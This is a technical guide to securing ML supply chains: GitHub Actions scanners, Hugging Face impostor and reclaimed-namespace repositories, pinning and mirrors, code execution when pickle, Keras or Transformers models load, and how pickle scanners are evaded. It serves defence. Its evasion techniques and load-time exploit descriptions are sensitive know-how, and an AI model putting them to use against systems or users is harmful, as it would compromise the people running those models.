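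Fares and colleagues recommend running at least actionlint and poutine, then adding a specialised pinning scanner, and semgrep if the project has time for it. Semgrep took a median of 28 seconds per workflow, while most of the other scanners took less than half a second. But poutine missed nearly nine in ten of the weaknesses that both it and zizmor are designed to detect. For a workflow that publishes software, zizmor is probably the better choice despite its false alarms.

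An organisation can also require a scan before every merge. Grafana Labs did this with zizmor, and its *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* reports that the check did not run on pull requests that were already open until someone pushed an empty commit or closed and reopened them.

All nine scanners are static, meaning they read files without running them. They mostly examine the actions a workflow names directly, not the further actions those call. They can also fail to trace untrusted text that passes through several variables before it reaches a command. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, follows such text using taint tracking and is free for public repositories. The researchers left it out of the comparison because they could not run its workflow rules on their own machines.

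Static scanners cannot predict whether a tag will later point to different code. Projects that called `trivy-action` by tag had the same workflow files before and during the attack, so a scan would have given the same result both times.

### Watching and blocking outbound traffic

A run-time monitor records what a job does, such as which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. In the Trivy attack, it could have shown the release job downloading source code from an address that differed from Aqua Security's by two letters. In the attack on `issues-helper`, it could have shown the job connecting to a server it had never used before.

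GitHub has been previewing a network firewall for workflows, but as of July 2026 it only logged traffic, and GitHub described blocking as future work. A project can add a third-party monitor, such as Harden-Runner or Bullfrog, to each job as another action. The monitor is then also a dependency that the team has to list and pin.

Blocking network connections works best with a list of permitted servers. A team can log a job's connections for a few weeks, allow the ones it recognises, and block the rest. A release may later fail because a package registry has moved its files to a new address, and someone has to update the list. A publishing job that contacts only GitHub and one registry needs a much shorter list than a test job that downloads hundreds of packages.

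Blocking connections to outside servers doesn't prevent every theft. The attackers of `tj-actions/changed-files` printed secrets to public job logs rather than sending them to an outside server. Most jobs also have to reach GitHub, where an attacker can store stolen data in a repository or an issue. A firewall outside the runner is harder to disable than a monitor running on the same machine, because hostile code in any step on GitHub's Linux runners can act as administrator and try to switch the monitor off.

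## Choosing a model repository and fixing its version

The invented company's settings file identifies its model only by a name, `parcel-lab/damage-classifier`. The part before the slash is a Hugging Face account, and the part after it is a repository in that account. The team should pin the model to a commit, as it did with its actions, but first it has to make sure it has the right repository.

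### What a model name guarantees

Account names on the hub are unique, so at any moment the full name leads to one repository, and only people with write access can change its files. But anyone can register an unused account name, including the name of a company that has not joined the hub yet, or publish another `damage-classifier` under a different account. An account name can also pass to a new owner.

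Users therefore judge a publisher by the other information on the hub:

| Signal | What it shows | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation verification | The organisation controls a certain web domain | Register a domain that resembles the real one |
| Account history | The account has existed and published for some time | Wait, or steal an established account |
| Downloads | The hub received requests for certain files | Send the requests with a script |
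| Likes | Other accounts clicked a button | Create the accounts |
| Model card | What the publisher wrote about the model | Copy the card of a real model |

Verification is probably the hardest of these to fake, but many honest publishers don't have it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found that 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) were verified. The hub has since grown to about 400,000 organisations, so the share may have changed.

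Download counts are much easier to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, usually `config.json`. This includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without downloading it. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says the hub counts repeated downloads by the same user separately. One company's automated tests could therefore add thousands of downloads a month. Publishers can pay for logs that distinguish between users, but someone choosing a model can't see them.

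The download totals can also be wrong. In June 2026, a developer noticed that the all-time count for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff replied in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that this was a known issue.

Even an accurate download count would measure a model's popularity rather than its safety. The lxyuan sentiment classifier, one of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, has more than 655,000 downloads.

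### Lookalike names

An attacker can register a name that readers mistake for a well-known one, such as `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, which replaces each g in "google" with a q (*TypoSmart*, 2025). Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns of accounts whose names exactly match those of known organisations. 5stars217, who built malicious models for authorised security tests, considered such false organisations the main reason these attacks were practical (*Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 2024).

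In *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, presented in June 2025, Ningyuan Li, Yanjie Zhao and three colleagues compared 1,020,755 models with the 100 most downloaded ones and found 1,574 that might be malicious imitations. Only about 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. They also found 302 suspicious names among 127,011 organisations, 4.8% of them with explicit malicious intent.

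The hub today could have fewer than 1,574 malicious lookalikes, because most of the suspects showed no sign of harm. It could also have more, because the comparison left out imitations of models outside the top 100, and the number of models on the hub has since roughly tripled.

The team can avoid lookalikes by following the link on the publisher's website instead of searching the hub. A reviewer should also compare every new model name in a pull request with that link, letter by letter.

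### The fake OpenAI release of May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter (`openai/privacy-filter`), a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026) describes an impostor repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, that copied the genuine model's description.

The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake on 7 May. The copied model card linked to OpenAI's real documentation, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The card differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, that script installed malware that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

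The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. TechRadar then wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had distributed malware to more than 240,000 computers.

HiddenLayer's report doesn't support that claim. The first version said the download count was "likely artificially inflated", and an update the next day changed this to "almost certainly". The evidence of inflation is strongest for the likes. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 had a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits.

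HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads. But 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is fewer than four requests a second, which a simple program could produce without downloading a complete file. The malware also worked only on Windows, and only if the user ran the script. The count is therefore almost useless for estimating the number of victims, and HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many computers were infected.

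Some of the accounts that had liked the fake also followed `anthfu`, an account that had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same malware on 24 April. Most appeared to be converted or modified versions of popular models, such as `anthfu/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF`. GGUF is a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers. Volunteers regularly publish such conversions, so an unfamiliar account name is less of a warning sign here than on a supposed official release. A team that needs a converted model can avoid the risk by downloading the official weights and converting them itself.

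### Account names that pass to a new owner

A team can choose the right repository and later receive a stranger's model under the same name, because anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organisation account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this problem.

Suppose the publisher of the company's model deletes its `parcel-lab` account. The service's next attempt to download the model fails with a "not found" error. If an attacker registers `parcel-lab` and creates a new `damage-classifier`, downloads work again, and the developers may assume the hub had a temporary fault.

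The attack is harder to notice if the publisher first transfers the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the service keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the settings file. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker recreates it with a model of the same name, the redirect stops and the service gets the attacker's model without interruption.

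By contrast, GitHub doesn't redirect calls to an action in a renamed repository, so the workflow fails, according to *Renaming a repository* in its documentation. This is less convenient, but it forces the project to correct the name.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face:

- On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that Google had marked as verified for deployment although the authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection to their own servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.
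- On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, they did the same with another deleted account. The connection had the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which could give an attacker a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment.

They removed the hostile code from both models afterwards. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, and thousands of GitHub projects that referred to model names an attacker could claim. They don't report any cases of criminals using the technique.

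Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose authors have deleted their accounts and blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither their write-up nor SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* mentions a fix by either company. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

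Hugging Face had known about a similar attack since 2023. In *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, Legit Security describes taking over `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the account `ai-forever`, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face said it already had a system for blocking the reuse of popular names, but The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reported that the automatic system covered only the most popular models and datasets. It had missed `sberbank-ai`, which Hugging Face blocked by hand after Legit Security's report.

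A team can look for this risk by requesting every model in its inventory and noting which account hosts each one. If the hub redirects a request, the team should check the new owner and update the name. If the hub returns "not found", the team should stop using the name, even if it later works again.

### Pinning a model to a commit

A call that loads a model uses the `main` branch by default, so adding `revision="main"` changes nothing. As with GitHub Actions, a tag can later point to a different commit, so only a full commit hash fixes the version.

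One hash isn't always enough. Suppose the company adds a language model that drafts replies to customers. Its weights are in one repository, its tokenizer is in a second, and its configuration refers to Python code in a third. The team would then need three pins, shortened here:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "parcel-lab/reply-writer",
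    revision="4be1...",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    code_revision="c07d...",
)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(
    "text-tools/tokenizer",
    revision="92fa...",
)
```

The first `revision` fixes the weights and configuration, and `code_revision` fixes the Python code in the third repository. Without `code_revision`, the library would run the newest code from that repository's `main` branch, even with the weights pinned. If the code is in the same repository as the weights, the first `revision` covers both. The tokenizer always needs its own `revision` because a separate call loads it. An adapter and its base model need separate pins for the same reason.

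The team should copy all 40 characters of each hash from the history of the `main` branch. Anyone can propose a change to a public model, and the hub stores the proposed commits in the same repository. A hash from a forum post might therefore identify a version that the publisher never accepted.

A pin also protects against the reuse of account names. Legit Security explains that an attacker's new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. If the attacker uploads the original commits to make the hash work, the service receives the original files. But a pin can't correct a bad choice of repository. A team that had pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have kept downloading the same malware for as long as it was available.

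Updating a pinned model takes more work than updating a pinned action, because a reviewer can't read the changes to the weights. The team has to run its own tests on the new version, for example by comparing how the old and new versions sort a few hundred photographs.

### Private mirrors and approved lists

A pinned download still fails if the publisher deletes the repository. For production systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend a private mirror, a copy of the model in storage the company controls. The team downloads the pinned commit, inspects it, copies it to that storage and changes the service to load it from there.

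The mirror also protects the service if someone breaks into the hub. In July 2026, an intruder gained access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and took several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If an intruder did alter a model, a service using a copy made before the change would not be affected.

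A mirror gives this protection only if it stores fixed versions. Some companies run a server that fetches any missing model from the hub by name and then keeps a copy. If an attacker has taken over the name, that server will copy the attacker's model.

The mirror must also include everything the model needs. The team can test this on a machine with an empty cache by setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which stops Hugging Face's Python libraries from contacting the hub. Loading then fails if the tokenizer or custom code is missing from the mirror.

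Storage costs depend on the size of the models. A small image classifier may take up a few hundred megabytes. One version of a language model the size of Qwen3.8-27B takes up 56 gigabytes, so a company that keeps three versions of each of 20 such models needs about 3.4 terabytes, and more if it stores backups or copies in several regions.

Companies can also use a mirror that someone else maintains. *Hugging Face Models on Foundry Managed Compute* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a preview service that Hugging Face runs with Microsoft. The two companies select popular models, review their licences, and correct or exclude those that would run external Python code when they load. Microsoft copies the weights into its own storage once, so a later change of ownership on the hub doesn't affect models already copied. The companies update the selection weekly, but it contains only thousands of the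 hub's models, so a new or obscure one may arrive late or not at all.

An approved list names the repositories and commits that developers may use, and an automatic check rejects any pull request that loads something else. The list needs almost no storage, but someone has to review each request to add to it, and developers who wait too long for approval may find ways around the list.

Waiting before approving a new model can help. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter within a day, so a three-day wait would have kept it out. The same wait would not have stopped the six `anthfu` repositories, which had been online for about two weeks when HiddenLayer reported them.

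## What code can run when a model is loaded

Pinning a commit means every download contains the same model files, but those files may contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading them can run code with all the permissions of the service that uses the model. The code may be in the weight file itself, or a settings file may name code stored elsewhere.

### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

A program holds a model in memory as a set of Python objects, such as a dictionary that links each layer's name to its tensor, or grid of numbers. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. For a tiny model with one layer, the list might look like this in plain words:

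```text
1. Find the function that creates an empty dictionary.
2. Call it.
3. Find the function that builds a tensor.
4. Call it with the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.
5. Store the result in the dictionary under "layer1".
6. Stop.
```

When a program loads the file, Python runs the instructions in order. Instructions 1 and 3 name functions, and ordinary pickle accepts any function that Python can import. Suppose someone inserts two instructions before the last one, the first to find the function `print` and the second to call it with the text "Hello". The program then displays "Hello" while loading the file and still gets a working model. An attacker would instead choose a function that starts other programs.

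Harmless model files call functions too, so a loader can't refuse every call. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, setting `weights_only=True` makes `torch.load` permit only the functions it needs to rebuild tensors and simple values such as text and dictionaries, plus any types the developer has added. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that this setting would become the default from version 2.6. As an example of the danger, the announcement mentions an intern at ByteDance who attacked large training runs by inserting code into saved models.

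The restriction works for files that contain only weights. Some older files contain a complete model object instead, and for these PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False`, which uses ordinary pickle loading, with all its risks.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a hostile file could run code even with `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), so adding the setting by hand doesn't make an old version safe. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, researchers from Alibaba Cloud described a way to bypass the setting using TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of the talk, explains that a separate engine with over 2,000 built-in operations processed these files, and that two of the operations could read and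 write files on the user's machine. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a later flaw that could let a file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code.

The function's documentation, PyTorch's *torch.load*, still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

### The nullifAI files of early 2025

On 6 February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two models on Hugging Face with malicious pickle files, and called the technique nullifAI. It had reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours.

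PyTorch normally packs its pickle file into a ZIP archive. The attacker used 7z instead, which `torch.load` can't open. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Hugging Face's pickle scanner, Picklescan, didn't flag the files. But the format also made the files less dangerous, because a victim would have had to unpack the archive before loading the pickle file inside. The first instructions in that pickle file opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands on the victim's machine. The rest of the file was damaged.

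ReversingLabs tested what happens when a program loads a damaged pickle file. It made a harmless pickle file that creates a small text file, then inserted an extra byte just before the final "stop" instruction. Python reported an error when it reached that byte, but it had already created the text file. Code may therefore have run even when a model fails to load.

Picklescan warned about the intact test file but reported only an error for the damaged one, because it checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to detect threats in damaged files. ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like tests of the method than a campaign, partly because neither imitated a popular model.

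### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement for pickle, and the format joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the numbers themselves follow. For a layer with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers, the header could be:

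```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
```

Six two-byte numbers take up 12 bytes, so the tensor, which starts at position 0 of the data, ends just before position 12. The loader copies those bytes into memory and treats them as numbers. Nothing in the format can name or call a function, so loading a safetensors file can't run code the way loading a pickle file can.

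A loader for such a simple format can still contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that the safetensors library accepted files with extra data that the header didn't describe. An attacker could have made a file that was valid both as safetensors and as another format, such as a Keras model, so that two programs would load different models from it. The library now rejects files whose header doesn't account for every byte of data.

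Safetensors files don't store a model's architecture, so the program needs code from somewhere else to build the model. The format also can't prevent harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights, because those weights are still ordinary numbers.

Transformers loads the safetensors weights if a repository has them, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. Otherwise, it can fall back on a pickle file. With `use_safetensors=True`, the call fails rather than loading the pickle file.

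### Python code in the model repository

The Transformers library includes code for hundreds of model architectures. A publisher who invents a new one can add Python files that define it to the model repository and name the class to load in `config.json`. Transformers runs these files only if the user changes `trust_remote_code` from its default of `False` to `True`. The code can then do anything the user can do, such as read credentials or delete files.

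The setting confuses some developers. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 612 discussions, issues and proposed code changes about this setting or a similar one in PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought the setting only allowed the library to load metadata, and others confused it with choosing a revision.

Siddiq and colleagues also counted the repositories with custom code on five hubs:

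| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All model repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

On the three large hubs, they counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file with a typical name, such as `tokenizer.py` or a name starting with `modeling_`. Some of these models may load without the custom code, perhaps because Transformers has since added their architecture, so the share that needs it is probably somewhat lower. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the models with custom code generate text. An image classifier like the company's is less likely to need custom code.

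The 1.74% doesn't include models that need no custom code but offer their weights only as pickle. Scanner warnings give a rough idea of how common unsafe files are. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that by April 2025, Protect AI had found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories it had scanned. This can't replace a count of pickle-only models, because a harmless pickle file may trigger no warning and a flagged repository may also contain a safetensors version.

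Siddiq and colleagues then checked the custom code with several scanners. They first narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run while a model loads. Bandit, a scanner for Python, reported at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false and are rarely dangerous. YARA, which looks for patterns typical of malware, matched files in 7.0% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. The Bandit and YARA results are therefore weak evidence of attacks.

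Another scanner, Semgrep, produced findings that are more relevant to loading. About a third concerned pickle in code that uses PyTorch, so custom code can open a pickle file itself even if the model's main weights are in safetensors.

### Flaws that bypassed the default setting

With `trust_remote_code=False`, Transformers should run only code that is already installed. In 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws that let a model's settings file bypass this protection.

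Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes how a model's `config.json` could make Transformers run an attacker's code. Transformers can download optimised code, called kernels, for the attention step, in which a language model relates the parts of a text to each other. An internal field determines which kernel the library uses. Transformers copied every field from the downloaded `config.json`, including this one, so an attacker could enter the name of a repository there. The library then downloaded the Python package from that repository and ran it without checking `trust_remote_code`. Pinning the model would have kept the name of the second repository from changing, but not the code in it, so its owner could have replaced harmless code with hostile code after a review.

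The attack worked only if the user had also installed the optional package `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, so fewer than 1% of those Transformers downloads were likely to be exposed. Pluto Security argues that the risk is higher than this share suggests, because `kernels` is common on the GPU machines that companies use in production, which often hold cloud credentials. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

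The second flaw affected LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between two images. Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-5241* explains that the library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's own `config.json` and used it when loading a nested part of the model. An attacker could override the user's `False` by writing `true` in that file.

A third, less serious flaw affected models with their own text-generation code. Transformers saved the Python file to disk before checking whether the user had agreed to run it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) confirms that the library didn't run the file at that point. But the file stayed in the cache even if the user refused, and a later load that the user trusted might use it.

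Transformers also called `torch.load` without `weights_only=True` in its `Trainer` class, which developers use to train models. OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) explains that with PyTorch versions before 2.6, this call loaded files with ordinary pickle.

| Flaw | Affected versions | First safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs despite `weights_only=True` (CVE-2025-32434) | PyTorch up to 2.5.1 | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
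| Memory corruption despite `weights_only=True` (CVE-2026-24747) | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | PyTorch 2.10.0 |
| `Trainer` uses ordinary pickle (CVE-2026-1839) | Transformers with PyTorch before 2.6 | PyTorch 2.6.0 |
| Settings file names a kernel (CVE-2026-4372) | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` | Transformers 5.3.0 |
| LightGlue settings override the user's (CVE-2026-5241) | Transformers before 5.5.0 | Transformers 5.5.0 |
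| Code reaches the disk before consent (CVE-2026-80047) | Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | Transformers 5.17.0 |

Some public records give different ranges of affected versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable to the kernel flaw, while Pluto Security, which discovered it, traces the vulnerable code to 4.56.0. For the last flaw, CERT/CC first listed 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected and knew of no fix, while OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* lists the later range. A team that installs at least PyTorch 2.10.0 and Transformers 5.17.0 gets all these fixes, whichever ranges are correct.

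### Layers that contain code

Keras, another machine-learning framework, saves a model as a ZIP archive with a `config.json` file that describes the layers. Most are standard layers that Keras builds from its own code. But a developer can write a Lambda layer, which wraps Python code, and Keras stores that code in the archive. By default, the setting `safe_mode=True` blocks such code during loading.

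Digregorio and colleagues tested whether this protection works. They compared how five frameworks save models, then read the source code of two tools advertised as loading complete models safely, Keras and Hugging Face's Skops library for models made with the scikit-learn framework. They found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in each tool, all of which could let a model file run any code.

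In the simplest attack on Keras, the settings file named a function from Python's standard library as if it were a layer. Keras called the function, so the attack needed no Lambda layer. Keras 3.9 limited the modules that the file could name, mostly to Keras's own. The researchers then built a Lambda layer that called functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off. The third flaw affected HDF5, an older model format that can also contain code. Until version 3.11.3, Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` for these files but ignored it without a warning.

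Google's security team declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability, although the Keras developers fixed it. The team told the researchers that safe mode wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only if the user approves them. In two of the flaws, Skops checked one field but used another to decide what to run. A user could approve a harmless type, such as Python's integer type, and still run the attacker's code. The third flaw was that the function that creates model cards silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a ZIP archive. The Skops developers fixed the first two flaws in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0.

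Keras and Skops both describe models in JSON, a text format that can't run code by itself. Loading becomes dangerous when the loader turns names in the text into Python functions, as happened with the kernel flaw in Transformers.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. They showed participants two pieces of Keras code that differed only in the safe-mode setting. With safe mode off, 44 worried that the model might run arbitrary code, compared with eight when it was on. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, the number fell from 28 to 13. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contacts, so the results may not apply to practitioners in general. But the same people answered both versions, so the difference suggests that the name "safe mode" reassures users more than it should.

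### The main formats compared

| Format | What it stores | Does it run code by design? | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with pickle (`.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth`) | Weights, or complete Python objects | Yes, with `weights_only=False` | Files could bypass the restricted loader |
| safetensors | Weights and a short description of each tensor | No | The library accepted undescribed extra data until after the 2023 audit |
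| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and often a chat template | No, though programs process the template | Memory errors in the program llama.cpp; code execution through a template in llama-cpp-python |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | No, unless the user adds a library of custom operations | Older versions of the onnx library could read files outside the model's folder |
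| Keras (`.keras`) | Architecture, weights and training settings | Yes, if it has a Lambda layer and `safe_mode=False` | Files could bypass safe mode |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes; the graph can access files | TensorFlow's developers call it unsafe for untrusted models |

A chat template in a GGUF file contains rules, written in a small template language, for turning a conversation into the text a language model expects. Until its developers fixed the problem in 2024, the Python package llama-cpp-python processed these rules without restricting what they could do.

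Experts disagree on how to classify ONNX and SavedModel. Snyk's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning File Formats* lists ONNX among the formats that can contain code-execution exploits and SavedModel among those that can't, while Digregorio and colleagues classify them the opposite way, probably because the two count different things. Snyk looks at exploits that run while a program rebuilds the model from the file, whereas a SavedModel can do harm later, when the program runs its graph. For ONNX, the risk depends mainly on whether the user also installs custom operations from an outside library, which a team should review as another dependency.

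### Loading an unfamiliar model

The company can use the following procedure for `parcel-lab/damage-classifier` and for any model it adds later.

**1. Use a data-only format if there is one.** The team looks for safetensors files in the pinned commit and loads the model with settings that rule out the alternatives:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForImageClassification

model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
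    "parcel-lab/damage-classifier",
    revision="3f9c...",
    use_safetensors=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

If this call works, the team can skip the next two steps.

**2. Convert pickle files on an isolated machine.** If the publisher offers only a pickle file, the team copies it to a temporary virtual machine without credentials or a network connection and converts it there:

```python
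import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu",
                     weights_only=True)
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

If `torch.load` rejects the file, the team should find out which type caused the error before considering `weights_only=False`. After the conversion, the team copies only `model.safetensors` off the machine, takes the settings file from the original repository, and deletes the machine. Hostile code in the pickle file can't carry over into the new file. It could have altered the weights during the conversion, but the publisher could have done that before uploading them anyway.

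**3. The team reads custom code before pinning it.** If the model needs `trust_remote_code=True`, the team first checks whether a newer version of Transformers supports the architecture without it. If none does, a developer reads the Python files at the commit the team plans to pin, starting with those listed in `config.json` and following their imports. Code that builds a model has little need to start other programs, contact a server, read environment variables or open a pickle file.

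**4. Load the model without credentials or network access.** PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the first test could look like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD/model:/model:ro" model-test
```

Here `model-test` is a container image with the team's test script and no credentials. The option `--network none` cuts off network access, and `:ro` makes the model folder read-only. `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` can't replace `--network none`, because hostile code can ignore it. A virtual machine isolates code more strongly than a container, which shares the host's kernel.

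Hostile code may also do nothing during a short test and become active weeks later, so the company should keep similar limits in production. Its service has to receive photographs and return results, but the part that runs the model doesn't need to open internet connections or hold the keys to the company's cloud account.

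## Checking model files for hidden code and weights for hidden behaviour

A team that has to use a pickle file can scan it before any program loads it. Model scanners look for code that would run during loading, so a "safe" label on a model's page refers only to code. Scanners can't find a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase. Methods for finding backdoors in weights are much less developed.

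### How scanners read a pickle file

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would call. A function that starts other programs would justify an alarm.

ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, mainly checks the function names in a model file against a list of forbidden functions. An attacker can get around it with a function that isn't on the list but calls one that is. Python and its common libraries contain tens of thousands of functions, so nobody can list every function that does this. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, accepts only functions on a list of permitted ones, which is harder to evade. But its default list covers little more than a few basic Python types, so it flags almost every real model.

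Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two lists. Users of the hub have to judge for themselves any function on neither list. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) doubt that this works, because many harmless models use unlisted functions, so users get used to the warnings and stop reading them, and because a dangerous function can have an innocent-looking name.

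*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files and had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", so about a third carried a warning.

The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no attacks. Most were versions of YOLO, a model that finds objects in images. The YOLO files use the Python function `getattr` to fetch parts of the model while rebuilding it. Attackers can also use `getattr` to reach forbidden functions, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a file is malicious.

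### Files built to evade scanners

Liu and colleagues tested four scanners: the open-source programs Picklescan and ModelScan, and the online services of Hugging Face and Protect AI. They built hostile files that used three kinds of evasion:

| Kind of evasion | Variants tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Packing the pickle data in a way that the framework can open but the scanner can't | 22 | 19 got past all four scanners |
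| Causing an error that stops the scanner | 9 | 7 got past all four |
| Calling functions that are missing from the scanner's list | 133 | The best scanner missed 89%; the others missed nearly all |

Each of the 22 packing variants contained an openly dangerous instruction that any of the scanners would normally recognise, so a miss meant that the scanner had not read the pickle data properly.

These figures show that an attacker who studies the scanners can build a file that passes all of them. They don't estimate how many real attacks get through, because Liu and colleagues searched for weaknesses. The study included no harmless files, so it gives no false-alarm rates.

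Protect AI improved its online scanner after the researchers reported the gaps, and Keras fixed one of the loading paths. NVIDIA fixed one path in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, but postponed work on another for a year because fixing it would have made the program unusable.

A clean result means only that the scanner found no instruction it flags as dangerous in the parts of the file it could read. Scanning is more likely to catch a careless attacker than a careful one.

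### Judging a function by its use

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to examine how a file uses a function. The framework's own loader first unpacks the file, which avoids most of the packing problem. When the loader reaches the pickle instructions, DITTO takes over and works through them without calling any suspicious function. It records what the file would pass to each function and what the file would do with the result. DITTO then removes routine steps from the record and sends the rest to a language model, which classifies the steps as part of rebuilding a model or part of an attack.

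The researchers tested it on 959 harmless and 92 hostile files:

| Scanner | Files it could process | Harmless files flagged | Hostile files missed | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 seconds |

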